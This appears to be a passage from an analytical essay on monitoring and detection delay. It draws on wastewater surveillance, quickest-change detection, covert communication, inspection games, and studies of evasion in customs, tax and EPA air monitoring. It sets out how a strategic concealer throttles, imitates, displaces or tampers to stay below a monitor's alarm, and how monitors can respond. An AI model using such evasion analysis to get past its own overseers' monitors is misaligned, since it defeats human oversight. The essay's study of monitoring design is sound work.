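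*Swift Realisation of Wastewater-Based SARS-CoV-2 Surveillance for Aircraft and Airports*, a field study in Berlin, reports that 26 pooled wastewater samples revealed some mutations missing from clinical data for the same period, even though laboratories had sequenced the virus from more than 50,000 patients. Each aircraft sample covered at most 158 to 235 passengers, and every aircraft sample contained the virus's genetic material. The travellers may have carried different variants from the local patients, in which case the gain came from sampling a new population as well as from pooling.

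The same study notes that in France, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and Australia, airport wastewater revealed the Omicron variant earlier than clinical surveillance or at the same time. This is encouraging but imprecise, since it would be true even if wastewater gave earlier warning in only one of the four countries. *Early detection of SARS-CoV-2 variants using genomic surveillance*, from Kigali, Rwanda, combined nasal swabs with aircraft wastewater and reports early detection of a later variant, JN.1. Flight length affected how often samples tested positive, so the number of flights sampled is an imperfect measure of coverage. *A bilateral US-UK airplane wastewater monitoring pilot* ran for six months at two connected airports and showed mainly that such monitoring is feasible.

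The evidence that sampling travellers can give early warning is therefore stronger than the evidence on how many days of warning each increase in coverage adds. To test the logarithmic formula directly, researchers could take the data from a densely sampled outbreak, discard most of the samples at random, and see how much later the alarm would have come.

Monitoring also has to cover the areas where outbreaks might begin. In the Stockholm study, one treatment plant served 33% of the population, but its virus levels reflected infections only in its own area. Officials needed data from two other plants to describe the whole city. Sampling more often at the first plant would not reveal an outbreak elsewhere until it spread to that plant's area.

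### False alarms and overloaded analysts

More sensors produce more false alarms if each sensor has its own alarm and nobody adjusts the thresholds. A hundred gauges that each give one false alarm per 1,000 days will together give one every 10 days. This is an objection to adding sensors, because analysts who are busy with false alarms could be slow to notice a real one.

The second part can be severe. Suppose analysts can check one alarm a day, and 200 gauges each give a false alarm every 100 days. Two false alarms arrive each day, so the backlog grows by one a day. After 100 days, a real alarm would wait 100 days if the analysts took the alarms in order. South Sudan's health system, which left most of its alerts unverified, may have had a similar problem.

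But the observer can make false alarms rarer without adding much delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. If each of the 200 gauges gives a false alarm every 400 days instead, the analysts receive one every two days and can keep up. This adds ln 4 / 0.125, or about 11 days, to the delay at each gauge. If many of the gauges register the same change, the observer can combine their readings into one alarm and detect the change sooner than before.

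Two refinements make this more practical. Halme, Nitzan and Koivunen (2021), in *Bayesian Quickest Detection of Propagating Spatial Events*, propose a method for monitoring many possible events at once that limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. This rate is close to what matters to an overloaded office, because it determines how much of the analysts' time is wasted. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, consider monitors that run for so long that a fixed threshold would almost certainly produce a false alarm eventually. They let the threshold rise with the logarithm of elapsed time, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the monitoring period.

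These responses work best when the observer knows what readings look like before and after a change. With messy data, a detector may use only a small part of the evidence. Itkin (2026) measured this in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* for programs that monitor a language model's output for invented claims. Allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), he estimated that the best possible delay was about 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM that assumed the data followed bell curves took 41 tokens. A trained neural network took 11 to 13 tokens on the invented passages it caught, but it caught fewer than a third of them. By his estimate, the network's score used less than a quarter of the evidence in the data.

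So an office with too many alerts may gain more from better analysis than from new sensors. But it doesn't follow that informative sensors slow detection when the observer sets sensible thresholds.

### Who sets the evidence rate

All these gains depend on *D* staying the same when the observer adds sensors. Premise 1 makes this a safe assumption for most natural processes.

Lorden's worst case relies on the same assumption. It allows the change to begin at the worst moment, after the most misleading run of earlier readings, but it takes the distribution of the later readings as given. Four independent gauges cut the delay from 55 days to 14 because each still provides 0.125 units of evidence a day. If adding the new gauges cut the evidence from each to a quarter of that, the delay would be 55 days again. An adversary that chooses *D* may be able to cause this.

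## Concealment: how a hidden activity stays below the alarm, and what that costs it

Suppose a factory is secretly discharging waste into a river. Its managers know about the gauges downstream and decide each day how much to discharge. They therefore control how quickly evidence accumulates, and adding gauges may change their behavior before it leads to earlier detection.

### Five responses to a monitor

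The managers could discharge less each day to keep the readings within their usual range (*throttling*). They could discharge during storms, when the river is murky anyway, to *imitate* normal behaviour. They could take the waste to a river without gauges (*displacement*), or dilute the samples or alter the log (*tampering*). Or they could treat the waste properly, in which case the gauges have *deterred* them and the harm stops.

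Extra gauges of the same kind have a different effect on each response. If the factory throttles its discharge to stay below the alarm, more gauges reduce how much it can discharge. They don't help against perfect imitation, in which a discharge during a storm produces exactly the readings the storm would have produced by itself. A chemical test for the waste might. Extra gauges help against tampering only if the managers can't reach either the gauges or the log that collects their readings. At the failed Oklahoma bank, where the chief executive allegedly altered the packets that went to the board, adding directors who read the same packets would not have made the board better informed.

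Premise 3 assumes that a concealer chooses what it emits with the monitor in mind. To do this, the concealer has to know roughly how the monitor works and be able to change what the monitor receives. How much it gains also depends on which responses are available. Throttling the activity is the easiest response to analyse, because the mathematics of the shortest delay also gives the largest activity that can stay hidden.

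### Throttling

Suppose that *n* gauges each give one reading a day, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1, and that the discharge shifts every reading by *a*. Each reading supplies *a*²/2 units of evidence on average, so over *T* days the gauges supply

*n a*² *T* / 2.

The managers want to keep this at or below a limit, *B*. The largest steady discharge that does so is

*a* = √(2*B* / (*nT*)),

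and the total discharge over the period is

*aT* = √(2*BT* / *n*).

With *B* = 3 and *T* = 100, one gauge allows a discharge of about 0.24 a day, for a total of 24.5. Four gauges allow about 0.12 a day, for a total of 12.2. In both cases the discharge can continue for all 100 days without the evidence passing the limit, so the three extra gauges halve the harm but do not shorten the lag.

A steady discharge is the best plan because evidence grows with the square of *a*. If the managers released all 24.5 units on one day, a single gauge would gather 300 units of evidence instead of 3.

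The limit *B* has to be well below the alarm threshold because the evidence fluctuates around its average. With the threshold of 6.9 from the earlier example, a CUSUM designed for exactly this discharge would still raise the alarm within the 100 days about 10% of the time. An observer who instead averages all the readings at the end and accepts a higher, 5% chance of a false alarm would catch the same discharge about 79% of the time. But an agency that applied this test to 1,000 honest factories would accuse about 50 of them every 100 days, and the concealer relies on the agency's reluctance to do that.

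The managers may also need to dispose of a fixed amount of waste. Disposing of 24.5 units under the same limit takes them 100 days with one gauge and 400 with four, so the extra gauges lengthen the lag from onset to alarm. But if the point of no return comes when the total reaches 24.5 units, the extra gauges also delay that point by 300 days, which gives somebody more time to discover the discharge in another way. The length of the lag alone is therefore a poor measure of what monitoring achieves against a throttler.

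### When throttling fails

Throttling requires an activity that still works when it is small and slow. If the discharge had to double every 4 days, its evidence would eventually pass any limit. Using four gauges instead of one would bring that moment forward by one doubling, or 4 days, just as it would for an outbreak that nobody is directing.

An activity may also need a minimum scale. If the factory must discharge at least 0.5 units a day to run its process, one gauge gathers 3 units of evidence in 24 days, and four gauges gather it in 6. In this case, the lag is inversely proportional to the number of gauges. Total discharge falls from 12 units to 3, a larger reduction than throttling would have allowed.

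The managers can also misjudge how many gauges there are. If they plan for one gauge when there are four, their discharge of 0.24 a day produces 12 units of evidence over 100 days instead of 3, and the evidence reaches the threshold of 6.9 around day 58 on average. If they believe there are four gauges when there is only one, they halve their discharge unnecessarily. A convincing dummy gauge therefore reduces the harm from a throttler as much as a real one does, though only a real one can raise an alarm.

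### The square-root law

Engineers who study hidden radio messages found a similar limit. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) considered a sender who transmits to a receiver while a warden listens for any sign of transmission. The receiver and the warden both hear the signal through random noise. The sender wants the receiver to decode the message and the warden to be unable to tell whether there was one.

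A sender can provably hide a number of bits proportional to √*n* in *n* uses of the channel. If the number of hidden bits grows faster than √*n*, either the warden's chance of error falls towards zero or the receiver can't decode the message reliably. The warden can enforce this limit by measuring only the signal's average power, without knowing anything about how the sender encodes messages.

The total that a sender can hide therefore grows without limit, but the amount per use falls towards zero. If 10,000 uses can hide 100 bits, a million uses can hide about 1,000. A throttler's total grows in the same way, with the square root of *T*. Both results follow because a small change to a probability distribution produces evidence proportional to the square of the change. Bash and colleagues use the same fact to explain a similar law for messages hidden in images.

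Bash and colleagues set a much stricter standard of secrecy than *B* = 3. If a warden guesses without listening, the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss add up to 1. Bash and colleagues require that sum to stay close to 1 even when the warden uses the best possible test. Limiting the total evidence to 0.02 is enough to keep the sum above 0.9. That limit would allow the factory with one gauge to discharge a total of 2 units in 100 days instead of 24.5. A concealer that wants to be safe from every observer, including those who tolerate frequent false alarms, has to give up most of its activity.

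The sender can hide a stronger signal than the factory can, because its pulses can be negative as well as positive, while the factory can only add waste to the river. In one version of the proof, the sign of each pulse is random, in a pattern that only the sender and the receiver know. The warden's average reading stays at zero and only the spread of the readings increases, so for small signals the evidence per reading falls from *a*²/2 to about *a*⁴/4. Over 10,000 readings with *B* = 3, a steady shift can be at most about 0.024, while a signal of random sign can be about 0.19, nearly eight times as strong.

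The proof also assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret beforehand. Even in the scheme with the shortest secret that Bash and colleagues offer, the secret is longer than the message when *n* is large. The sender must also know a minimum level for the warden's noise, because otherwise even a total proportional to √*n* might be too much.

Later work showed that the law holds widely. In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) constrained the Kullback-Leibler divergence directly, as *B* does here, and again found that the hidden total grows with the square root of *n*. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) extends the analysis to noise that does not follow a bell curve.

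But the square-root law has exceptions. The result for general channels in Wang and colleagues excludes any channel where a mixture of the sender's signals would look to the warden exactly like silence. On such a channel, the sender could transmit without leaving any evidence. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), a review, describes another exception, in which the sender hides a message in the timing of items passing through a queue. With a long enough secret key, the hidden total can then grow in proportion to *n*. So the square-root limit applies to a concealer that has to leave some trace, and a good enough imitator can exceed it.

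### Hiding in measurement error

Nuclear inspectors have to deal with throttling in practice. They compare the amount of material a plant should have, according to its books, with the amount it actually has. *Game theoretical treatment of material accountability problems Part 1* explains that, because measurements are imperfect, a shortfall could come from either someone taking material or a small measurement error.

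Suppose a plant's yearly balance has a measurement error with a standard deviation of 3 kg, and the inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. They have about a 26% chance of catching a thief who takes 3 kg. If better instruments halve the error, that chance rises to about 64%. But the thief can bring it back down to 26% by taking 1.5 kg, in which case the better instruments have halved the theft without making the inspectors any more likely to notice it.

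A thief can also choose how to spread the theft over the year. *Game-Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* treats this as a game in which one side chooses a plan for diverting material and the other chooses a statistical test. When the speed of detection doesn't matter, the solution is a test that adds up all the material unaccounted for over the whole period. This total counts every month equally, so the thief gains nothing by choosing when to steal. If the test gave less weight to March than to June, a thief who knew the weights would steal in March.

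The same study also analyses a version in which early detection matters and the thief can see the interim balances. If the balances show a large shortfall, the thief can abandon the plan partway through. A suspicious reading may then stop the theft without leading to an alarm, and the inspectors would never learn that their measurements had stopped it.

### Inspection games

The theory of *inspection games* covers a different kind of monitoring, in which an inspector makes a limited number of visits. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir explain in *Inspection games* (2002) that the field began with arms control in the 1960s and extends statistical testing to opponents who act strategically. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) was one of the first analyses of how best to use a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of periods or events.

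*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution to Dresher's game. Suppose an inspector can make one inspection in ten months, and the *inspectee* can break the rules in at most one of those months. The inspectee gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught. An inspection in the month of the violation always catches it, and the inspectee can see when the inspector visits.

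The best inspection plan is random, with a 1 in 11 chance of a visit in the first month. An inspectee who breaks the rules immediately therefore succeeds 10 times in 11 and gets caught once, for an average gain of 9/11, or 0.82. The inspectee can instead behave until the visit is over and break the rules afterwards. The visit comes within the first nine months with probability 9/11, so this option also gains 9/11 on average, and the inspector never catches anyone. If no visit has come after nine months, the inspectee knows it must come in the tenth, and behaves.

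More inspections make the patient option less likely to succeed, because the inspections are less likely to run out early. The inspectee succeeds 64% of the time with two inspections and 20% of the time with five. If the inspectee can break the rules in as many months as it likes, a second inspection reduces its expected gain from 4.1 to 2.1. Monitoring again reduces the harm, but the inspector may still never catch a violation.

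Announcing the plan can help the inspector. Von Stengel extends a result by the mathematician Michael Maschler to show that if the inspector publicly commits to the same random schedule, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. An inspectee who couldn't count the visits would not know when it was safe to start breaking the rules.

In these games the payoff depends on whether the inspector catches the violation. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) also analyses games about the detection lag itself, in which the inspector tries to minimise the time from the start of a violation to its detection and the violator tries to maximise it. One of its models, credited to a 1982 paper by Diamond, shows how much the lag depends on the opponent.

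Suppose an inspector visits a site at the end of every year and can make one extra visit during the year. Each visit catches any violation already under way. If the problem is a machine fault that is equally likely to start on any day, a mid-year visit makes the average lag before detection 3 months. A violator who knows about the mid-year visit will start just after it and go undetected for 6 months. If the inspector randomizes the date optimally, the violator's average lag is at most 12/*e*, or about 4.4 months, compared with 12 months without the extra visit.

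In this model, more monitoring can shorten a delay caused by concealment. The extra visit works because the violator can't make the violation small enough for the inspector to miss. The violator can choose only when to start, and the random inspection date removes most of the benefit of that choice. Many real inspections are less reliable, but the model suggests that an occasional thorough search at an unpredictable time may shorten the delay more than a continuous gauge if the violator can stay below the gauge's alarm level.

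How much the length of the lag matters also depends on the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has estimated how long it takes to turn various materials into the metal parts of a bomb. Avenhaus and Krieger report that these estimates range from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. They therefore also study games in which the inspector wins only by detecting the violation within a critical time. In such a game, shortening the lag from 12 months to 4.4 months would make a large difference for low-enriched uranium but very little for plutonium metal.

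### Detectors that expect evasion

The observer might overcome concealment by anticipating it. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) compares two detectors that try to distinguish intruders on a computer network from normal users. An attacker can alter the messages before either detector receives them. The *passive* detector treats the messages as genuine, while the *proactive* one allows for tampering.

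Altering messages has a price, which Hu and colleagues call a "lying cost". They measure the distortion by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the altered messages and the genuine ones, and multiply it by a price, *λ*. The attacker minimises the chance of detection plus this cost. If the passive detector would have caught an honest intruder with probability *P*, its chance after the attacker's best distortion is

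*P e*^(−1/*λ*) / (*P e*^(−1/*λ*) + 1 − *P*).

Suppose a detector would catch 80% of intruders if none of them lied. It catches 60% when the penalty for lying is 1, 35% when it is 0.5, and 3% when it is 0.2. With no penalty, it catches nobody, and with a penalty high enough to deter all lying, it catches the full 80%.

The proactive detector performs better than the passive one but worse than a detector that faces no attacker. It still depends on lying carrying a substantial penalty for the attacker. Hu and colleagues show that without any penalty, the attacker can make the two kinds of message so similar that the proactive detector never raises an alarm, even though it allows for lying. This is possible whenever intruders are a minority and the detector raises an alarm only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

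They tried the model on 25,193 records from a simulated US Air Force network of the late 1990s, in which log-in attempts failed for about 97% of intruders and 29% of normal users. The proactive detector again did better than the passive one. With repeated messages from the same user, both approached perfect detection, although more slowly than without an attacker. The original data included the attacks, but the evasion was calculated from the model, so this test does not establish how well either detector would do against a real person trying to hide.

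The results for repeated messages and for throttling differ because they assume different penalties for concealment. In the model by Hu and colleagues, the attacker incurs a penalty for distorting each message and always leaves some difference between intruders and normal users, which adds up over time. A throttler can keep the evidence below the limit for as long as it likes by making the daily difference smaller the longer it plans to continue.

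### What hiding costs

The strongest objection to the argument is that concealers give up a lot to stay hidden, so a well-monitored one may not find hiding worthwhile. For example, a factory that would discharge 1 unit a day if nobody were watching has to cut its discharge by three-quarters to stay below the alarm level with one gauge, and by seven-eighths with four.

Each accomplice makes exposure more likely. If each has a 2% chance per year of telling someone, a scheme with ten accomplices has an 18% chance of exposure each year and a 60% chance over four and a half years. False records also have to agree with one another. A false invoice should match the delivery note, the bank statement and the stock count, and each new document adds comparisons that could expose the scheme. Going from five documents to twenty raises the number of pairs that can be compared from 10 to 190.

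Some of these costs recur or grow. A banker who hides an unpaid loan by issuing a new loan to repay it has to do the same when the new loan comes due, and by then interest has increased the amount.

If concealment becomes burdensome enough, the concealer gives up. *Inspection games* usually assume that a violation will take place, but *Inspector Leadership* (2009) questions this assumption because the inspectee could choose to obey the rules. *Timely inspection and deterrence* states that inspections deter a violation when the inspectee can expect to gain less from it than from behaving legally.

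In the throttling model, extra gauges can make a hidden discharge unprofitable. Suppose that each unit of discharge saves the factory 1 unit of money and that hiding it for 100 days costs 10. With one gauge, the factory gains 24.5 − 10 = 14.5. With four it gains 2.2, and with six it breaks even. With seven it would lose money, so it stops discharging even though no gauge has ever raised an alarm.

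But the result changes if the factory pays the 10 only once, for example to build a hidden pipe. It can then spread the discharge over 1,000 days instead of 100. With seven gauges, it can discharge a total of 29 units in that time, which is worth nearly three times what the pipe cost. A one-off cost therefore deters only concealers that are impatient or expect to be caught in another way.

A running cost is harder to avoid than a one-off cost. If hiding costs 0.1 a day and there are seven gauges, the factory does best to discharge for about 21 days and then stop, with a gain of about 2. Continuing longer would let it discharge more in total, but the extra discharge would be worth less than the extra cost of hiding. Monitoring that imposes a recurring cost on a concealer, such as checks that each require a new false record, therefore deters more than monitoring it can defeat once.

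A more skilled concealer also has to give up less to stay hidden. If the factory learns to halve the trace that each unit of waste leaves in the readings, the evidence falls to a quarter, which cancels the effect of going from one gauge to four. To keep up, an agency would have to quadruple its gauges each time the factory halved the trace. The objection that monitoring forces a concealer to give something up therefore holds for a concealer of fixed ability, but is much weaker when the concealer can learn.

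### False reassurance

Deterrence and successful concealment both produce clean readings. Observers treat clean readings as good news, but how good the news is depends on whether the monitor could have caught the activity.

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a factory is secretly discharging waste. The inspector uses a monitor, believing that it catches 80% of such cases and never gives a false alarm, and it finds nothing. Out of 1,000 similar factories, 100 would be discharging waste, and 20 of those would pass, along with the 900 that are not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this factory is discharging waste is now 20/920, or about 2%.

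But if a factory that discharges can always pass, all 100 of them do, and the chance that a factory that passes is discharging is still 100/1,000, or 10%. The clean result gives the inspector no information, but the inspector believes that the risk has fallen by more than three-quarters.

Repeating the test makes the mistake worse. After three clean results that the inspector wrongly treats as independent, the estimated risk falls to about 1 in 1,100, but if discharging factories can always pass, the correct figure is still 1 in 10. A mixed population is probably more realistic. If a fifth of the discharging factories can always pass and the monitor catches 80% of the others each time, one clean result reduces the risk to 3.8% and three reduce it to 2.2%. Further tests hardly change the risk, because the monitor has already caught nearly all the factories it can catch.

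The 80% figure may come from biased evidence. If investigators know of 100 past cases and the monitor detected 80 of them, 80% looks like a reasonable estimate. But if nobody ever discovered another 100 cases, the monitor caught only 40%, and a clean result should reduce the risk from 10% to about 6%. A better estimate would come from tests in which people who know how the monitor works try to get past it, provided they are as skilled as the real concealers.

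False reassurance can also lengthen the lag. Suppose an annual audit would have found the discharge within 12 months, but the inspector cancels the audit because the new gauges show nothing. The factory can then keep discharging for longer than it could have without the gauges.

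## Displacement: when watching one channel moves the activity to another

A concealer that would lose too much by throttling may move the activity instead. Under premise 4 of the argument, it often can, because it has another practical way to do the same thing, one that the monitor sees less well. Economists have tested this in customs, tax and air pollution, and criminologists in policing. Most of their studies measure how much of the activity continued, not how long it went undiscovered, so they are better evidence about premise 4 than about the detection lag.

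### A smuggler with two methods

Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, gives a simple model of the choice. An importer would owe a total of *S* in duty if it were honest, and it decides what share of its goods, *σ*, to smuggle. Method *i* has a fixed cost, *Fᵢ*, such as the cost of setting up a front company. It also has a running cost, *cᵢσ*², which covers bribes and expected penalties and rises steeply because large-scale smuggling is harder to hide. The importer's gain is

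*Sσ* − *cᵢσ*² − *Fᵢ*.

This is largest when *σ* = *S*/(2*cᵢ*), and the gain is then *S*²/(4*cᵢ*) − *Fᵢ*.

Suppose *S* is 4. Method 1 has a running-cost parameter of 5 and no fixed cost, so the importer would smuggle 40% of its goods and gain 0.8. Method 2 has a lower running-cost parameter, 4, but a fixed cost of 0.3. The importer would smuggle 50% of its goods with method 2 and gain 0.7. It therefore chooses method 1.

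The government then starts to monitor method 1, which raises *c*₁ from 5 to 8. If the importer had no other method, it would cut its smuggling to 25% of its goods and gain 0.5. But it can still gain 0.7 with method 2, so it switches. The monitoring has made method 1 unattractive, as the government intended, and has left the importer slightly worse off, but the importer now smuggles 50% of its goods instead of 40%.

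An importer with a stake of 2 would instead keep using method 1 and cut its smuggling from 20% to 12.5%. With method 2, the duty it saved would exceed the running cost by only 0.25, which is less than the fixed cost of 0.3. With these costs, the monitoring makes importers switch only if their stakes are between about 3.1 and 4.9. Importers with larger stakes were already using method 2, so the monitoring does not affect them.

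The result also depends on the government monitoring only one method. If it had raised the running costs of both methods by 60%, the importer with a stake of 4 would have stayed with method 1 and smuggled 25% of its goods.

### Small shipments in the Philippines

Yang tested the model on a customs reform in the Philippines. Between November 1989 and February 1992, the country required private inspectors to check imports from nine Asian economies, including Japan and Taiwan, before shipment. Imports from almost everywhere else needed no such inspection, so they served as a comparison group.

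Shipments with a declared value below $5,000 were exempt. Importers exploited this by splitting large shipments or understating their value. In May 1990 the government lowered the limit to $2,500 without warning. Shipments declared just above the new limit became rarer, and shipments declared between $500 and $2,500 became much more common. In November the government lowered the limit again, to $500, and shipments in that range became rarer too.

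Two exemptions remained. Shipments declared below $500 still needed no inspection, but they made up only about 0.3% of imports from the nine economies, hardly more than before. The other exemption was for export processing zones, where factories could import materials without paying duty or having them inspected. Local informants told Yang that some of these goods ended up on the domestic market. The zones' share of imports from the nine economies rose from 4.9% before the reform to 9.1% afterwards. Their share of imports from the comparison countries rose only from 5.2% to 5.7%.

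In Yang's main estimate, the reform reduced the use of small shipments by 1.7 percentage points of total imports and increased the use of the zones by 2.7 points. The estimated net change was a rise of 1.0 point with a standard error of 1.3, so he could not reject the hypothesis that total duty avoidance stayed the same. This does not show that it did, because the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 3.5.

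The differences between products are more convincing evidence than the total shift to the zones. The shift was larger for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes, as the model predicts. For paper products, a tariff 10 percentage points higher would have moved another 1.6% of imports into the zones. Importers were probably not just avoiding inspection delays, since inspections take no longer when the tariff is high. Some firms may have relocated to the zones and avoided duty legally, but the government would have lost that revenue too.

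Yang estimates that the government collected an extra $22 million in duty on small shipments, but lost $33 million through the zones and paid $28 million for additional inspections. Some savings on inspection fees elsewhere reduced the net loss to about $37 million.

### Revenue and costs in Ecuador

The activity can move to another line on the same form. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent nearly 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less revenue than records from their customers, banks and customs implied. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compared the firms' tax returns before and after the notices.

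Most firms did nothing, and only 11% to 19% filed an amended return, depending on the round. Some of the e-mails never arrived, and the authority could legally prosecute a firm for not responding only if it had delivered the notice by hand. The authority had already detected these firms' discrepancies, and the remaining delay was in the response.

Among firms that did raise their reported revenue, those whose notice stated the amount the authority had calculated added 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy, while those whose notice omitted it added 36 cents. This suggests that firms admitted the revenue they thought the authority could prove.

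The firms that amended their returns also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. Ecuador taxes profit, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. When the notice stated the size of the discrepancy, taxable profit rose by less than 4 cents per dollar of it. If the amending firms had corrected only their revenue, they would have owed about $23 million more in tax, but the notices raised about $2 million.

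Some of the added costs may have been genuine. Firms sometimes understate both revenue and costs to look small, and Carrillo and colleagues found that 26% of all returns reported lower costs than outside records implied. But genuine costs cannot easily explain the whole pattern. Of the firms that raised their revenue, 38% had originally reported none at all. The added costs closely matched the added revenue, even for sums of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and firms most often put them under "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority can hardly check without a full audit.

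The authority had outside information about most firms' revenue but only part of their costs, so when it checked revenue better, firms shifted their misreporting to costs. Such cross-checks work much better in Denmark, where third parties report nearly all of most people's income.

### Pollution on unwatched days

A monitor can also watch the right channel only part of the time. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to judge whether counties meet national limits on particle pollution. Many run only one day in six, and the EPA used to publish the dates a year in advance.

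*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution near 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on the other five days of the six-day cycle, which did not differ noticeably from one another. Sites with daily monitoring showed no such gap. Where a monitor was retired, the gap disappeared, even though the official calendar still listed the days it would have run. It is hard to think of a cause other than monitoring that would follow the same six-day cycle and stop when the monitor was retired.

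After a monitor was retired, pollution rose on the days it used to monitor and changed little on the others. So polluters had been cutting back on monitored days without making up for it later in the week, which is not displacement in the strict sense. The monitoring slightly reduced pollution one day in six, but it also made the air on the other five days look cleaner than it was.

The error from sampling one day in six always has the same sign, so more years of readings on the same schedule cannot remove it, whereas a few years would average out most random noise. The gap between unmonitored and monitored days exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month was above the annual limit, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. For example, if a county had 15.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre on unmonitored days, 7% more than on monitored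 days, its monitor would record about 14.5, just below the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time.

Local governments may have helped to arrange the cleaner days. When they expect bad air, many issue public alerts and ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue an alert on a monitored day. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories. These factories pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, so their operators may find it easier to choose when to produce.

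More frequent monitoring seemed to help. At sites that ran one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) used a different set of pollution estimates, for 2014 to 2020, and found nearly the reverse of what Zou found. On average, pollution was about 9% higher when one-in-three-day sites were off and about 4% higher on the occasional days when daily sites were off. The result for one-in-six-day sites was inconclusive. The difference from Zou may come from the years or from the data, since the newer estimates draw partly on the ground monitors' own readings, which could make days with and without readings harder to compare.

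The inspector general's office also examined sites individually. Of 423 sites that ran intermittently at some point between 2016 and 2020, 151 (35.7%) had worse air on average when the monitor was off. So did 22 of 609 daily sites (3.6%), although a gap is harder to detect at these sites because they have few days off. Some sites had cleaner air when the monitor was off. The office concluded that there is a risk of underreported pollution, but that its results do not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site. According to E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*, the office also cited an earlier incident in Texas, in which an unnamed entity used state data to change its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor.

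The office recommended that the EPA stop circulating the schedule widely, and the EPA agreed. This may achieve little if the cycle stays fixed, because anyone who learns one monitoring date can work out the rest. State and local agencies also still need the schedule to run the monitors, and they face penalties if the air is too dirty. Random dates would be harder to exploit, as in the inspection games, but Zou notes that the EPA chose a fixed cycle to avoid the administrative cost of a random one.

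### Who can switch the monitor off

Daily monitoring removes the gaps in the schedule, but someone still has to run the monitor. In the United States this is usually a state or local agency, and a monitor can typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter.

In September 2013, officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing severe traffic jams. A particle monitor on the roof of a nearby fire station in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed faulty equipment. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined whether the monitor tended to miss other days when the authorities expected bad air.

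They used pollution alerts to identify those days. Across 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, the monitor's rate of successful readings, usually 88%, fell by about 10 percentage points in the week around an alert and by about 29 points on the alert day and the day before.

They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors that were supposed to take readings every day. Most showed no drop in readings around alerts, but about 12%, or roughly 160, showed a statistically significant change. Chance alone would produce about 68 such results, so flagging monitors this way would produce many false positives. But the flagged monitors clustered in particular places, which chance does not explain well. In the Phoenix area, for example, 23 of 86 monitors were flagged, while Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors but very few flagged ones. Monitors in counties that were breaking the federal limits were also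 more likely to be flagged.

EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. This could be true of some agencies, but the data would be biased either way, because the missing days are unusually dirty. Mu and colleagues estimated that the suspicious particle monitors would have recorded more than 15 micrograms per cubic metre on 23% of the days they missed.

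China tried to solve this problem by installing automatic monitors that send readings directly to the central government, bypassing local officials. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone, He and colleagues found that reported concentrations of coarse particles rose by 35% immediately after cities switched to these monitors, and stayed higher. Cities switched on different days, so a sudden rise in actual pollution is unlikely to explain the increase. The figures reported before automation had been much too low.

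This is good evidence against a pessimistic reading of the argument. The concealment relied on people altering or withholding readings, and the new monitors made that much harder. The central government could then learn about pollution the day it happened, whereas before it might never have learned of it.

Continuous sensing closes gaps in time within a channel, but it does not extend monitoring to unwatched channels. The US particle network in Zou's study covered just over 600 counties, home to about 70% of the population. Running all its monitors every hour would still leave a factory in any other county unmonitored. Mu and colleagues also cite research finding that states place their monitors strategically and that polluters choose their locations strategically.

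### When the activity did not move

Criminologists have studied displacement for longer than economists have, and they have mostly found less of it. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of *situational crime prevention*, measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras that make a particular crime harder to commit. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for example to another place, time or target. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a spillover benefit, in which crime also fell where nobody had added protection.

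The 26% is the share of observations that found some displacement, not the share of crime that moved. In 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the amounts, the displaced crime was usually smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

Later reviews of policing had similar findings. *Hot Spots Policing and Crime Reduction* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) combined 65 studies of extra policing in small, high-crime areas. Where the studies also measured crime nearby, it was more likely to fall than to rise.

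Spillover benefits are easy to explain if offenders don't know exactly where the extra protection ends. A thief who has heard about new cameras may avoid the whole neighbourhood. Similarly, the factory managers in the earlier example cut their discharges more than they needed to when they overestimated the number of gauges.

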